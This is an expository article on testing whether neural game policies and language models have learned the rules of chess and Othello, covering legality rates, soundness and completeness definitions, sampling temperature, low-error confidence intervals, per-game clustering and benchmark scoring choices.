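# Testing whether a learned game policy knows the rules: legality rates, teacher agreement and ranking metrics

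## What it means for a game policy to know the rules

A game policy is a function that takes the current situation in a game and gives a score or a probability to every action it could output. In most recent work the function is a neural network trained on games between people, moves from a strong program, or games it has played against itself. The network may learn something equivalent to the rule that a bishop moves diagonally until a piece blocks it, or it may learn habits that agree with the rule in ordinary games and break it elsewhere. Researchers try to tell these cases apart by counting illegal moves, comparing the policy's choices with a teacher's, and checking whether legal moves rank above illegal ones.

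Most of this work uses chess or Othello, where a program can check every answer. In ordinary text, it is hard to measure how accurately a language model represents the situation the text describes. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) proposed chess as a cleaner setting because its rules are deterministic and anyone can compute the true state of the board after any sequence of moves.

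### From a position to a move

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, the paper that introduced the program AlphaZero, write the policy as a list of probabilities p_a = Pr(a|s), one for each action a in position s. Typically a network first computes a raw score z_a for each action, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

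p_a = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b)

The resulting probabilities sum to 1, so raising one action's probability lowers the total for the others. Since an exponential is never zero, every action gets some probability, even one that makes no sense in the current position.

The sum runs over the action vocabulary, the full list of actions that the policy can output, legal or not. The designer fixes this list before training, and it is the same in every position. For Othello it has 60 entries, one for each square that starts empty. For Go, AlphaZero has 362, one for each of the 361 points on the board and one for the pass. In chess the number depends on the notation. AlphaZero's chess vocabulary has 4,672 moves, from 64 starting squares and 73 ways of leaving each, and some of these moves would run off the edge of the board. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues,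 2024) uses 1,968 moves, each consisting of a starting square and a destination, as in e2e4. These are 1,456 queen-like moves on an empty board, 336 knight moves and 176 pawn promotions. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so a policy that picked from the 1,968 at random would choose a legal one roughly once in 66 tries.

Some models output a move in parts. The model of Toshniwal and colleagues has a vocabulary of 77 symbols, including the 64 squares, and outputs the starting square and then the destination. The probability of the whole move is the probability of the starting square multiplied by the probability of the destination given that start.

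Ruoss and colleagues use one of two kinds of input, a board description in a format called FEN. It is a line of text that lists the pieces square by square, then the side to move, the castling rights, any square open to an *en passant* capture, and two move counters. The extra fields matter because the placement of the pieces doesn't fully determine which moves are legal. For example, a king that has moved and returned to its square looks the same as one that never moved, but it can no longer castle. FEN omits earlier positions, so the network cannot detect a draw by threefold repetition, but this doesn't affect which moves are legal next.

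Other models receive only the game history, the list of moves so far, and never a board. Two examples are Othello-GPT (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022, *Emergent World Representations*) and Allie, a chess model trained to play like people (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024, *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*). The moves determine the board exactly, as *Chess-World-Model* (2026) notes, but the network has to work out the position itself. To make a legal move, according to Toshniwal and colleagues, it must infer whose turn it is, represent where every piece stands, select a piece that can move, and move it legally.

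A history model can therefore make an illegal move either because it has tracked the board incorrectly or because it has learned a rule incorrectly. After e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6, White's bishop on f1 can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. If the model moves it to g1, then on Toshniwal and colleagues' reading it may have lost track of what kind of piece is on f1, since no bishop moves like that. If the model moves it to g2, it has more likely lost track of the white pawn there. AlphaZero's input falls between the two kinds, since it includes the current board and the seven before it.

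The program must still choose a move from these probabilities. Greedy choice takes the action with the highest probability. Sampling draws an action at random in proportion to the probabilities, sometimes after dividing the raw scores by a number called the temperature; a value below 1 favours the leading actions more strongly. Zhang and colleagues ran one version of Allie that sampled at temperature 1 and another that always played the top move. Ruoss and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.005 in the first five moves of their online games to create variety. The method affects legality because sampling can play an illegal action ranked third, which greedy choice never would.

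A teacher is the source of the moves that a policy is trained to imitate or compared with. Ruoss and colleagues used the chess engine Stockfish 16, which evaluated each legal move for 50 milliseconds to identify a best one. Zhang and colleagues used the human players of the website Lichess. Imitation training treats the teacher's choices as correct answers. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes its simplest form, behavioural cloning, as ordinary supervised learning on pairs of a state and an expert's action.

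Masking means that an outside rule checker removes illegal actions before the policy chooses or trains. Silver and colleagues set the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescale the rest. *Learning to Play Othello with Deep Neural Networks* (2017) includes the mask in its definition of the policy, which picks the legal move with the highest confidence. A masked policy cannot play an illegal move whatever its network has learned, so a test of the network has to use the unmasked output.

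### The referee

The marking is exact because a program, the referee, returns the legal set for any position, meaning all the actions the rules allow there. For chess, Toshniwal and colleagues used python-chess, a free software library. Its documentation, python-chess' *Core*, shows the two operations an examiner needs. One lists the legal moves (the starting position has 20), and the other tests whether a given move, such as g1f3, is legal. To mark a model that takes move histories as input, the examiner plays the moves in order on the program's board and then retrieves the legal set.

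A script that uses python-chess to check legality can still produce wrong results. The library's basic command for playing a move does not check legality, though some other commands raise an error if the move is illegal. If a script uses the basic command to play a model's illegal move, it will check every later move against a corrupted board. The library also offers a list of *pseudo-legal* moves, which may leave the player's own king in check, so a test that used this list would count some illegal moves as legal. Finally, the library's test for a valid position covers only basic requirements, so a position can pass even if no legal game could reach it, which matters when researchers invent unusual positions.

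The code that decides which moves are legal also needs checking. Programmers use it to count every possible sequence of moves up to some length and compare the totals with published ones. From the starting position, Chess Programming Wiki's *Perft Results* gives 20 sequences of one move, 400 of two, 8,902 of three and 197,281 of four, where a move by either side counts as one. One of the wiki's test positions exposed bugs in engines several years old at a depth of only three moves. The exactness of the legality check therefore depends on testing rather than proof, but for a widely used library the remaining doubt is probably negligible compared with the other uncertainties in these experiments.

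### Soundness, completeness and separation

Someone who claims that a policy knows the rules may mean that it chooses only legal moves. This is soundness, and Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, define it formally for models that take histories. Let Σ be the action vocabulary and let s be a history, a finite sequence of actions from Σ. The rules are a function W, where W(s) ⊆ Σ is the set of legal continuations of s. A history is valid if each action in it was a legal continuation of the ones before. The model M assigns a probability M(a|s) to each action, and a decoding policy m picks one action; for greedy choice, m(s) = argmax_a M(a|s). Then:

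*M with m is sound if m(s) ∈ W(s) for every valid history s with W(s) ≠ ∅.*

The condition W(s) ≠ ∅ excludes finished games, because after checkmate or stalemate no legal move exists and any answer would be wrong. The validity condition excludes nonsensical inputs, but not pointless play. A game in which both players shuffle their knights back and forth for forty moves is a valid history, and the policy must respond to it with a legal move.

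The word "every" makes soundness very demanding. A single counterexample refutes it, and no practical amount of testing can establish it, because there are about 2 × 10²¹ move sequences of length fifteen alone from the starting position. Balogh and Jelasity found that none of their 24 models was sound, even though the models with the most training data had legal-move ratios between 99.75% and 99.98% on ordinary test games.

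Soundness is also a property of a network and its action-selection rule together, and the definition assumes that the rule chooses one action per history. For a policy that samples from its full distribution, the natural extension is to require that every action it could draw is legal. An unmasked softmax network fails this requirement because it gives each illegal action a little probability. For sampling policies, it is therefore more useful to measure how much probability goes to illegal actions.

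The claim can also mean that the policy treats every legal move as possible, a property called completeness. Softmax gives every legal move a positive probability automatically, so any softmax policy would meet a requirement of "more than zero". The definition therefore needs a threshold ε. A policy is complete at ε if M(a|s) ≥ ε for every valid history s and every legal action a. Choosing ε is awkward because if a position has R legal moves, they cannot all have a probability above 1/R. This limit is 0.05 in the starting position, which has 20 legal moves, and about 0.021 in another of the Chess Programming Wiki's test positions, which has 48. A policy could therefore just meet a threshold of 0.05 in the first position but not in the second. Balogh and Jelasity count the absence of such a threshold as an advantage of their method.

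Completeness alone is also easy to achieve. A policy that spreads its probability evenly over all 1,968 chess moves is complete at ε = 0.0005, but it nearly always plays an illegal move.

Theorists of language generation have studied the same two demands in general form, with a "language" in place of the set of legal games. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe an algorithm that eventually produces only valid new strings but may draw them from a narrow part of the language. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026) notes that guaranteeing validity leaves open how much of the language the algorithm covers. Kalavasis and Mehrotra (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, call invalid output "hallucination" and failure to cover the valid range "mode collapse".

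Balogh and Jelasity rely on this theory when they set completeness aside. They note that soundness alone is possible in theory, but that a model both sound and complete is impossible to learn from samples even for simple classes of languages, a result that goes back to E. Mark Gold in 1967. The theorem does not rule out a network that learns all the legal moves of chess, because it concerns a learner that must cope with any language in a large family and has only valid examples to go on. Chess is a single game, and training can include other signals, such as the negative examples that Kalavasis and Mehrotra suggest may help. The theory does give a reason not to infer completeness from soundness.

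The remaining reading is separation, which requires the policy to score every legal move above every illegal one, with no threshold. Formally, M(a|s) > M(b|s) for every valid history s, every a in W(s) and every b outside W(s). Separation guarantees soundness under greedy choice, because an illegal move cannot rank first if a legal move outscores it. But a policy can be sound under greedy choice without separation, since it can rank one legal move first and other legal moves below illegal ones. Separation also does not guarantee completeness at a fixed ε, because a legal move can have a probability of one in a billion as long as every illegal move has a lower probability.

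None of these properties amounts to playing well, as a simple case shows:

Suppose that in every position a policy gives each legal move the same probability and each illegal move zero. This policy is sound, as complete as any policy can be, and perfectly separated, but it chooses among the legal moves at random.

If one of 30 legal moves gives checkmate, a policy that chooses uniformly among legal moves finds it once in thirty tries. Othello-GPT is close to a real example of such a policy. Li and colleagues trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves, which contain no strategy to learn, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. Skill and legality also differed in a chess model. In *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) trained a network to imitate Stockfish without restricting its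 output to legal moves. On 1,000 ordinary test positions, every move it chose was legal, and 56.3% matched Stockfish's first choice. Even a perfect player may lack one of the three properties. If it put nearly all its probability on the best move, it would be sound under greedy choice but would fail completeness at any useful threshold.

### A ten-action example

Consider an artificial game with ten actions in its vocabulary, A to J. In one position the rules allow four of them, and the teacher plays B. The policy gives these probabilities, with the last four actions level:

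| Action | Probability | Legal? | Teacher's move |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | yes | |
| B | 0.20 | yes | ✓ |
| C | 0.10 | no | |
| D | 0.05 | yes | |
| E | 0.03 | no | |
| F | 0.01 | yes | |
| G | 0.0025 | no | |
| H | 0.0025 | no | |
| I | 0.0025 | no | |
| J | 0.0025 | no | |

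## Counting illegal moves: the legality rate

In the ten-action position, greedy choice plays A, which is legal, but sampling will sometimes play an illegal action. A legality rate, like soundness, therefore depends on both the network and how its moves are chosen. It also depends on the test positions.

Let s₁, …, s_N be the test positions. The legality rate of the top move is the share of them in which the highest-scored action is legal:

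L_top = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[argmax_a M(a|sᵢ) ∈ W(sᵢ)]

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the bracketed statement is true and 0 otherwise. For the legality rate of a sampled move, the examiner draws one action from M(·|sᵢ) in each position and counts how many are legal. The whole-game rate is the share of games in which every move by the policy is legal. It can differ greatly from the other two rates. For example, a policy that makes exactly one illegal move in every 40-move game has a per-move legality rate of 97.5% and a whole-game rate of 0%.

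### Illegal probability and temperature

The illegal probability of a position is the total probability that the policy gives to illegal actions there:

I(s) = Σ_{a ∉ W(s)} M(a|s)

If a program samples one action from the policy, the chance that the action is illegal is I(s). The average of I(s) over the test positions is therefore the expected rate of illegal actions under sampling. In the ten-action example, I(s) is 0.10 + 0.03 + 4 × 0.0025 = 0.14, so a program that samples would choose an illegal action 14% of the time.

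An examiner who can read the probabilities doesn't need to draw moves. A thousand draws from the ten-action position would give an estimate near 14% with a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, while adding up six probabilities gives 14% exactly. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using the probabilities directly in tests of language models generally, because this removes the noise from the draw and leaves only the noise from the choice of questions. If the examiner does draw moves, 100 draws from each of 10 positions are not 1,000 independent trials. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, calls pooling repeated measurements this way a key statistical error. The sum is easy to compute when the vocabulary lists whole moves. A language model that writes its moves as text has no such list, so its examiners usually have to sample.

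Temperature changes the illegal probability. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature T has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling:

p_a(T) = p_a^(1/T) / Σ_b p_b^(1/T)

At T = 0.5, this means squaring each probability. The squares of all ten probabilities add up to 0.413525, and those of the illegal actions add up to 0.010925, so the illegal share is 0.010925 / 0.413525, or about 2.6%. Another common method, top-k sampling, keeps only the k most probable actions and samples among them. With k = 4, it keeps A, B, C and D, and plays the illegal C with probability 0.10 / 0.95, or about 10.5%.

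| Way of choosing in the ten-action position | Chance of an illegal action |
|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% |
| Sampling, temperature 0.5 | 2.6% |
| Sampling among the top four | 10.5% |
| Sampling, temperature 1 | 14% |
| Sampling, temperature 2 | 31% |

A lower temperature helps here only because the top action is legal. Suppose instead that an illegal action has probability 0.40 and three legal ones have 0.20 each. Sampling then picks the illegal action 40% of the time at temperature 1 and 57% of the time at 0.5, and greedy choice always picks it. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make a test less noisy, because this changes the behaviour being tested.

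It is therefore worth reporting both the top-move rate and the illegal probability, as Zhang and colleagues did for Allie, whose top move was legal in 100.0% of ordinary positions while 0.2% of its probability went to illegal moves. An examiner can also split the illegal probability by the rule each action breaks. Marosi and Antal (2026) did this in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, testing chess models at 8,313 positions with the king in check. After ordinary training, a model gave 2% of its probability to moves that would have been legal if the king had not been in check. A model of the same size whose training had never scored its replies to check gave such moves 48%. Because check arises on about 7% of boards, this failure would add only about 3.4 percentage points to the illegal probability averaged over all positions.

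### What zero errors can show

A policy that chooses a legal move in all 1,000 test positions may still have an error rate above zero. If the true rate is p and the positions are independent, the chance of seeing no error in n positions is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that would still give a clean test one time in twenty, set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and take logarithms:

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0

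For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. By this "rule of three", zero errors in n trials are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 positions. Medical researchers apply the rule to side effects that did not appear in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the rule for samples above 30 and adds that one should also ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for such effects.

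The chess model of Mészáros and colleagues chose a legal move in all 1,000 ordinary test positions, but when it played full games of standard chess in tournaments, its legality rate was 99.92%, or one illegal move in 1,250. These results don't conflict, because a policy with that error rate would make no illegal moves in 1,000 independent positions about 45% of the time. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that pawn promotions may explain the tournament errors. They trained the model without the unusual boards that promotions create, and such boards made up 0.29% of those it faced in the tournaments. They may be right, but a test of 1,000 positions is too small to show that the model always chose legal moves on ordinary boards.

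The interval most researchers attach to a percentage fails when errors are very rare. It is p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed rate and n is the sample size. With zero errors, its width is zero. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out this fault in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* and show by simulation that the interval is also too narrow more generally. With 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They regard the method as sound for thousands of questions, but very low error rates cause problems even in large tests. With one, two or three errors in 1,000 positions, for example, the interval extends below zero.

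Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For zero errors in 1,000, the interval runs from 0% to 0.38%. This is a little wider than the rule of three gives, partly because the rule puts its whole 5% risk on one side. For two errors in 1,000, the interval runs from 0.05% to 0.73%. An observed legality rate of 99.8% is therefore consistent with a true rate between about 99.3% and 99.95%, a range that matters a good deal over a whole game.

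### From single moves to whole games

If each move is legal with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that all m moves in a game are legal is qᵐ. For a game with 40 moves by the policy:

| Legality rate per move | Games without an illegal move |
|---|---|
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.7% | 89% |
| 99.8% | 92% |
| 99.9% | 96% |
| 99.99% | 99.6% |

A test of 1,000 positions with no illegal moves cannot rule out a per-move legality rate of 99.7%, at which 11% of games contain an illegal move. Keeping 99% of games free of illegal moves requires a per-move rate of 99.975%, and establishing that rate would take about 12,000 independent positions without an error. Similar per-move rates can also produce very different shares of clean games. Balogh and Jelasity's 24 models had per-move rates between 94.65% and 99.98% on unseen games. Over 40 independent moves, the lowest of these rates gives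 11% clean games and the highest gives 99%.

Real errors are not independent, though, and the true share of clean games can lie on either side of the calculated one. Consider three policies, each with a legality rate of 99% over 40-move games:

- One has a 1% chance of error on every move, which gives 67% clean games.
- Another plays perfectly in 98% of games and makes an illegal move half the time in the rest, which gives 98% clean games.
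- A third is perfect except at one hard position in every game, where it fails 40% of the time, which gives 60% clean games.

Nobody can tell these policies apart from the per-move rate. The examiner has to count games as well.

A model's error rate over two moves can be much higher than the rate calculated from single moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello games, each with and without pretraining on ordinary text. With the full set of synthetic games, every version produced fewer than 0.1% illegal moves when it generated only the next move. If errors were independent, two moves would contain an error less than 0.2% of the time, but when the models generated two moves in a row, the error rate was between 2.8% and 6.2%. They conclude that testing only the next move misses part of the difficulty.

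The whole-game rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Balogh and Jelasity had each model continue 1,000 openings from its training games, playing both sides, while a program corrected White's illegal moves. One model, trained on 16 million human games, had a per-move rate of 99.85% but failed as Black in 28.7% of these games. It made about 42 moves per game, so independent errors would predict about 6%. But Balogh and Jelasity also count it as a failure if the model announces the end of a game that is not over, and only 3.0% of the games failed through an illegal move. The early endings are partly understandable, since 70% of the model's training games ended by resignation, agreement or lack of time. But models trained on random games that never ended this way made the same mistake. The share of failed games rose to 62.3% when the program sampled among the model's four most likely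 symbols instead of taking the top one.

A legality test also needs a rule for what happens after an illegal move. The game may end, a program may substitute a legal move, or the policy may try again. *SPIN-Bench* (2025), a test of planning in language models, counts a game as lost through illegal moves only after ten illegal attempts in a row within one turn. It therefore reports both the share of games lost this way and the number of illegal moves per turn, which can differ greatly. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of being illegal, ten failures in a row would occur in about one turn in a thousand, and the model would lose about 4% of 40-turn games this way.

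### Positions from the same game

Researchers often build a test set by taking every position from a number of games, but 1,000 positions from 25 games contain less information than 1,000 positions from 1,000 games. Successive positions share most of their pieces, and a history model that misplaces a knight may repeat the error for many moves. Difficult positions also cluster within games. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026), positions with the king in check accounted for between 57% and 97% of each language model's illegal moves on boards with randomly placed pieces, so a game with a long series of checks adds many hard positions to the test set.

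Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, which *GYROval* gives as 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the average number of positions per game and ρ is the correlation between results in the same game. If ρ is 0.1 and each game supplies 40 positions, the design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 39 = 4.9. A thousand positions are then equivalent to about 204 independent ones, so if the test finds no errors, the rule of three puts the upper bound on the error rate at about 1.5% instead of 0.3%. But ρ can't be estimated from a test with no errors, so the safest course is to treat each game as one observation. If 25 games contain no illegal moves, the true share of games with an illegal move could still be as high as 11%.

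If the test does contain errors, the examiner can calculate a clustered standard error. In the formula that Miller gives, sᵢ,c is the score on position i of game c (1 for a legal move, 0 for an illegal one) and s̄ is the average score:

SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (sᵢ,c − s̄)(sⱼ,c − s̄) )

The extra term grows when errors occur in the same games. Suppose a policy makes 40 errors in 4,000 positions from 100 games of 40 moves. The ordinary standard error is 0.16 percentage points regardless of which games contain the errors. If the errors are in 40 different games, the clustered standard error is 0.12 points. If two games contain 20 errors each, it is 0.70 points, more than four times the ordinary figure. Miller found a comparable increase in practice on a reading test with many questions about each passage, where clustering made the standard error about three times larger.

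Resampling by game, a form of the bootstrap, deals with the same problem without a formula. The examiner draws 100 games at random from the 100 test games, allowing repeats, and calculates the legality rate over all the positions in the games drawn. The examiner repeats this some 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. In the case where two games contain all the errors, the interval for the error rate runs from 0% to 2.5%, because the middle 95% of resamples contain between zero and five copies of the bad games.

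Neither method works well with few games. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and Bowyer and colleagues found that both bootstrap and ordinary intervals were too narrow in small samples. Resampling also gives an interval of zero width if the policy makes no errors in the test. If enough games are available, taking one position from each avoids most of these difficulties.

### Othello-GPT and its baselines

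The best-known legality results come from Othello-GPT. Li and colleagues gave the network no information that its vocabulary entries were squares, or about which squares were neighbours. They used a synthetic set of 20 million random games and a championship set of about 140,000 games between people, and trained on four fifths of the championship set. To test the network, they gave it every partial game from games left out of training and checked whether its top prediction was a legal next move.

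| Othello-GPT | Illegal top moves |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 93.29% |
| Trained on championship games | 5.17% |
| Trained on synthetic games | 0.01% |
| Trained on synthetic games without one of the four openings | 0.02% |

The synthetic validation set held nearly 3.8 million games, so the sampling error in the 0.01% error rate is probably small. If errors were independent, about 0.6% of 60-move games would contain at least one at this rate, compared with about 96% at the championship rate.

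The gap between 5.17% and 0.01% may reflect the amount of training data as well as strategic play, since the two training sets differ in size by a factor of more than 150. Later experiments by Yuan and Søgaard help separate the two explanations. Their version of the same kind of network had an error rate of 13.6% after training on 200,000 synthetic games and 5.6% after training on the full championship set, which had fewer games. Each rate was measured on test games of the same kind as the training games, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the number of games probably explains much of the gap that Li and colleagues found.

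As a baseline, the untrained network's top move was legal 6.71% of the time, so neither Othello's rules nor the network's design makes almost any choice legal. A trained network could still beat this baseline through simple habits, without learning the rules. A policy that had learned only to avoid occupied squares would have been a harder baseline, because it would probably do much better than 6.71%, especially near the end of the game, when few empty squares remain.

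To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues removed every Othello game that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of the tree of possible games. The network trained on the rest still had an error rate of only 0.02%, so it cannot have been relying on stored sequences of moves.

Li and colleagues note that different sequences can lead to the same board, so some of the test boards may have appeared in training through other sequences. The four openings are also mirror images or rotations of one another, so the quarter left out of training contains no kind of situation that the other three lack. The experiment therefore shows only that the network can handle new sequences of familiar kinds. Later experiments tested more directly whether it tracks the state of the board.

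### Errors by piece in an early chess model

An overall rate can also hide which rules a policy has learned. In *Navigating Human Language Models with Synthetic Agents*, Feldman and Bucchiarone (2020) further trained OpenAI's small GPT-2 language model on about 23,000 chess games rewritten as simple English. They had it continue each of eight sentence openings, such as "In move 20", thousands of times. A program then extracted the moves from the text and checked them.

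| Piece | Moves | Illegal | Share illegal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 51,408 | 14 | 0.03% |
| Rook | 25,997 | 35 | 0.13% |
| Bishop | 19,310 | 68 | 0.35% |
| Knight | 23,369 | 35 | 0.15% |
| Queen | 16,260 | 332 | 2.04% |
| King | 19,972 | 19 | 0.10% |
| All | 156,316 | 503 | 0.32% |

Queen moves made up about a tenth of all moves but two thirds of the errors. Feldman and Bucchiarone attribute the differences between pieces to how often each piece moves and how many squares it can reach. They suggest that bishops are harder than rooks because a diagonal move changes both the row and the column. Models trained on less text support this. With a sixteenth of the text, 63.13% of bishop moves were illegal, against 0.06% of rook moves. An average over all pieces would have hidden that this model had learned how rooks move almost perfectly but had hardly learned how bishops move.

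The error rate also depends on how it is averaged. Feldman and Bucchiarone give their main model's error rate as 0.32% in one place and 0.47% in another. The lower figure is total errors divided by total moves. The higher is the unweighted average of the error rates for the six piece types, so rare queen moves count as much as common pawn moves.

These counts use a looser test than the legality rate in the Othello experiment. The program checked each move "against the rules for moves by piece", such as whether a bishop had moved diagonally or a rook in a straight line. A fragment that begins at move 20 doesn't determine the board position, so the program couldn't compare the move with a list of legal ones. It could miss a queen that jumped over a pawn, or a move that left the king in check. The 0.32% is therefore best read as a rate of impossible piece movements, and the share of moves that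 would be illegal in a real game was probably higher. Feldman and Bucchiarone also ran the program on the human games, in case the model had learned from wrongly transcribed ones, and found no errors.

### What to report with a legality rate

A report of a legality rate should specify which games the test positions came from, whether the policy or another player made the earlier moves, and how many positions have features, such as check, that make errors more likely. It should also describe how the policy's moves were chosen, including the temperature and any restriction to the top-ranked actions, and state that illegal moves were not masked. If the rate covers whole games, the report should include what happened after an illegal move and whether wrongly declaring the game over counted as one.

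A report should give the number of games as well as the number of positions, much as Miller recommends giving the number of clusters beside the number of questions. The interval should come from a method that suits low error rates and accounts for the grouping of positions by game. To compare two policies, Miller advises testing both on the same questions and analysing the difference on each question. This reduces the noise in the comparison because policies tend to fail in the same hard positions.

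A baseline shows how high the legality rate would be without learning. An untrained network or a uniform choice is the minimum baseline, but a simple heuristic, such as playing on any empty square in Othello, is more informative. For the policy with 40 errors in two of its 100 games, an adequate statement would be: "The unmasked policy's top move was legal in 3,960 of 4,000 positions (99.0%) from 100 unseen human games. Resampling by game gives an interval of 97.5% to 100%. All the errors fell in two games. A uniform choice from the 1,968 moves would be legal about 1.5% of the time."

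## Language models that write their moves as text

A policy with a fixed vocabulary always outputs a move, legal or illegal. A general-purpose language model writes text instead, and a program has to find the move in it. If the model never names a move, or names it in a place or format the program doesn't handle, the program can't extract an answer. An answer can also be readable but ambiguous. In standard algebraic notation, the usual way of writing chess moves, "Nd2" means that a knight goes to d2, but White may have knights on b1 and f3 that can both go there. A clear answer can also break the rules. In one example from *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, GPT-3.5 promoted a pawn while its own king was in check. Of these three failures, only a clear illegal move is direct evidence of an error about the position or the rules.

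Let u be the share of unreadable answers, i the share of illegal moves and ℓ the share of legal ones, so that u + i + ℓ = 1. (An examiner has to assign ambiguous answers to one of these groups.) A study can then report either of two failure rates:

pooled rate = u + i

illegal share of readable answers = i / (i + ℓ)

The second rate describes all the model's answers only if the unreadable ones would have been legal as often as the readable ones. Without that assumption, the true illegal share could be anywhere from i, if every unreadable answer was a legal move, to i + u, if every one was illegal.

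### Half the answers unreadable, few of them illegal

*ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) had language models play full games of chess and counted unreadable and illegal answers separately. In "standard" mode, for models that reason before answering, the prompt gives the board in FEN. "Blitz" mode gives other models the same board and allows but does not require reasoning. "Blindfold" mode gives only the moves so far, as a conversation. In each mode the prompt may also list the legal moves. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are not a guide to current models.

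| Model and set-up in full games | Unreadable | Illegal | Legal | Illegal share of readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, board, no list | 51.1% | 1.6% | 47.3% | 3.3% |
| o3, history only, no list | 7.4% | 2.1% | 90.6% | 2.3% |
| GPT-4.1, board, no list | 9.8% | 18.4% | 71.8% | 20.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, board, no list | 0% | 30.7% | 69.3% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, board and list | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99.6% | 0.2% |

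Few of the readable answers from OpenAI's o3 were illegal moves, whether or not it could see the board. A pooled count of illegal moves and unreadable answers puts its failure rate at 52.7% with the board visible. That count might suggest that o3 hardly knew how the pieces move, and it would imply that its rate of legal moves nearly doubled when the board disappeared. But the illegal share of 1.6% with the board visible doesn't show that o3 moved legally 98.4% of the time, because half of the attempts behind that figure contained no readable move. From these games alone, its illegal share could be anything from 1.6% to 52.7%.

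Another test by Liu and colleagues narrows this range. They gave 1,000 separate positions to o3, with the same kind of prompt and no list, and 98.0% of its answers were both readable and legal. So the unreadable answers in full games probably had little to do with the rules. Liu and colleagues attribute them to a failure to follow the required format, and note that such models often corrected the format on a later attempt. But a failure to follow the format can't be the whole explanation, since o3 followed it almost perfectly on single positions.

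### Counting unreadable answers as illegal

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* uses the pooled count. Its 1,500 positions are 500 common opening positions, 500 reached by ten random moves from each side, and 500 with pieces on random squares. Each model was given the board in FEN, without a list of legal moves, and had one attempt. Unreadable and ambiguous answers counted as illegal.

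This choice hardly mattered for the GPT and Gemini models, because at most 0.67% of each model's answers were unreadable. For Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026, 14.4% were unreadable. The study limited Claude's answers to 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), and 201 answers hit the limit, 200 of them on boards with randomly placed pieces. On those boards, the study counted 360 of Claude's 500 answers (72.0%) as illegal, but about 197 of the 360 were incomplete. Without the answers that hit the limit, the illegal rate is 54.3% of 300. Depending on what moves the incomplete answers would have contained, the true rate could be anywhere from about 33% to 72%.

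The study defends its count by noting that the prompt asked for a short answer in a fixed format and described any deviation as a failed attempt. That standard is fair for testing whether a model follows instructions, but not for testing whether it knows the rules. Dropping the incomplete answers isn't neutral either, because Claude may have reasoned longest about the hardest positions. The study warns against treating 54.3% as the rate Claude would have had without the limit. A higher limit would have been the best solution.

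The measured rate of illegal moves also depends on the notation. Each model wrote its move twice in the same answer, once in standard algebraic notation and once as a starting square and destination. Over all 1,500 positions, GPT-4o's illegal rate was 41.5% in the first notation and 36.7% in the second, while GPT-3.5's was 74.7% in the first and 80.3% in the second. A difference of five percentage points between two studies may therefore be due only to the notation each used to check legality.

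### Listing the legal moves

Many benchmarks include the legal moves in the prompt because weaker models can hardly finish a game without them. Liu and colleagues tested the same 1,000 positions with and without a list:

| Model (2025 results, board shown) | Legal with a list | Legal without a list |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 96.2% | 9.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess | 92.9% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% |
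| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% |
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% |

Liu and colleagues produced Qwen3-8B-Chess by further training Qwen3-8B, a small general-purpose model from Alibaba, on chess, first with written examples and then by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning reward had a weight of 0.1 for a readable answer, 0.3 for a legal move and 0.6 for one of Stockfish's three best moves. The original model had the higher legality rate when the models were given a list of the legal moves. Without the list, it gave a legal move less than a tenth of the time, while the trained model did so in seven positions out of eight.

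When the prompt lists the legal moves, a model can achieve a high legality rate by copying moves from the list, which requires no knowledge of chess. The 99.6% for Qwen3-8B-Chess in full games with a list therefore doesn't show whether it had learned the rules. Its 69.3% without a list is relevant evidence, though it understates the model's knowledge because of how the games handled retries. A low rate with a list is a failure to follow instructions. Seed-Coder-8B-Instruct, another small model, gave an illegal move in 43.5% of its attempts in full games even though the prompt listed every legal one.

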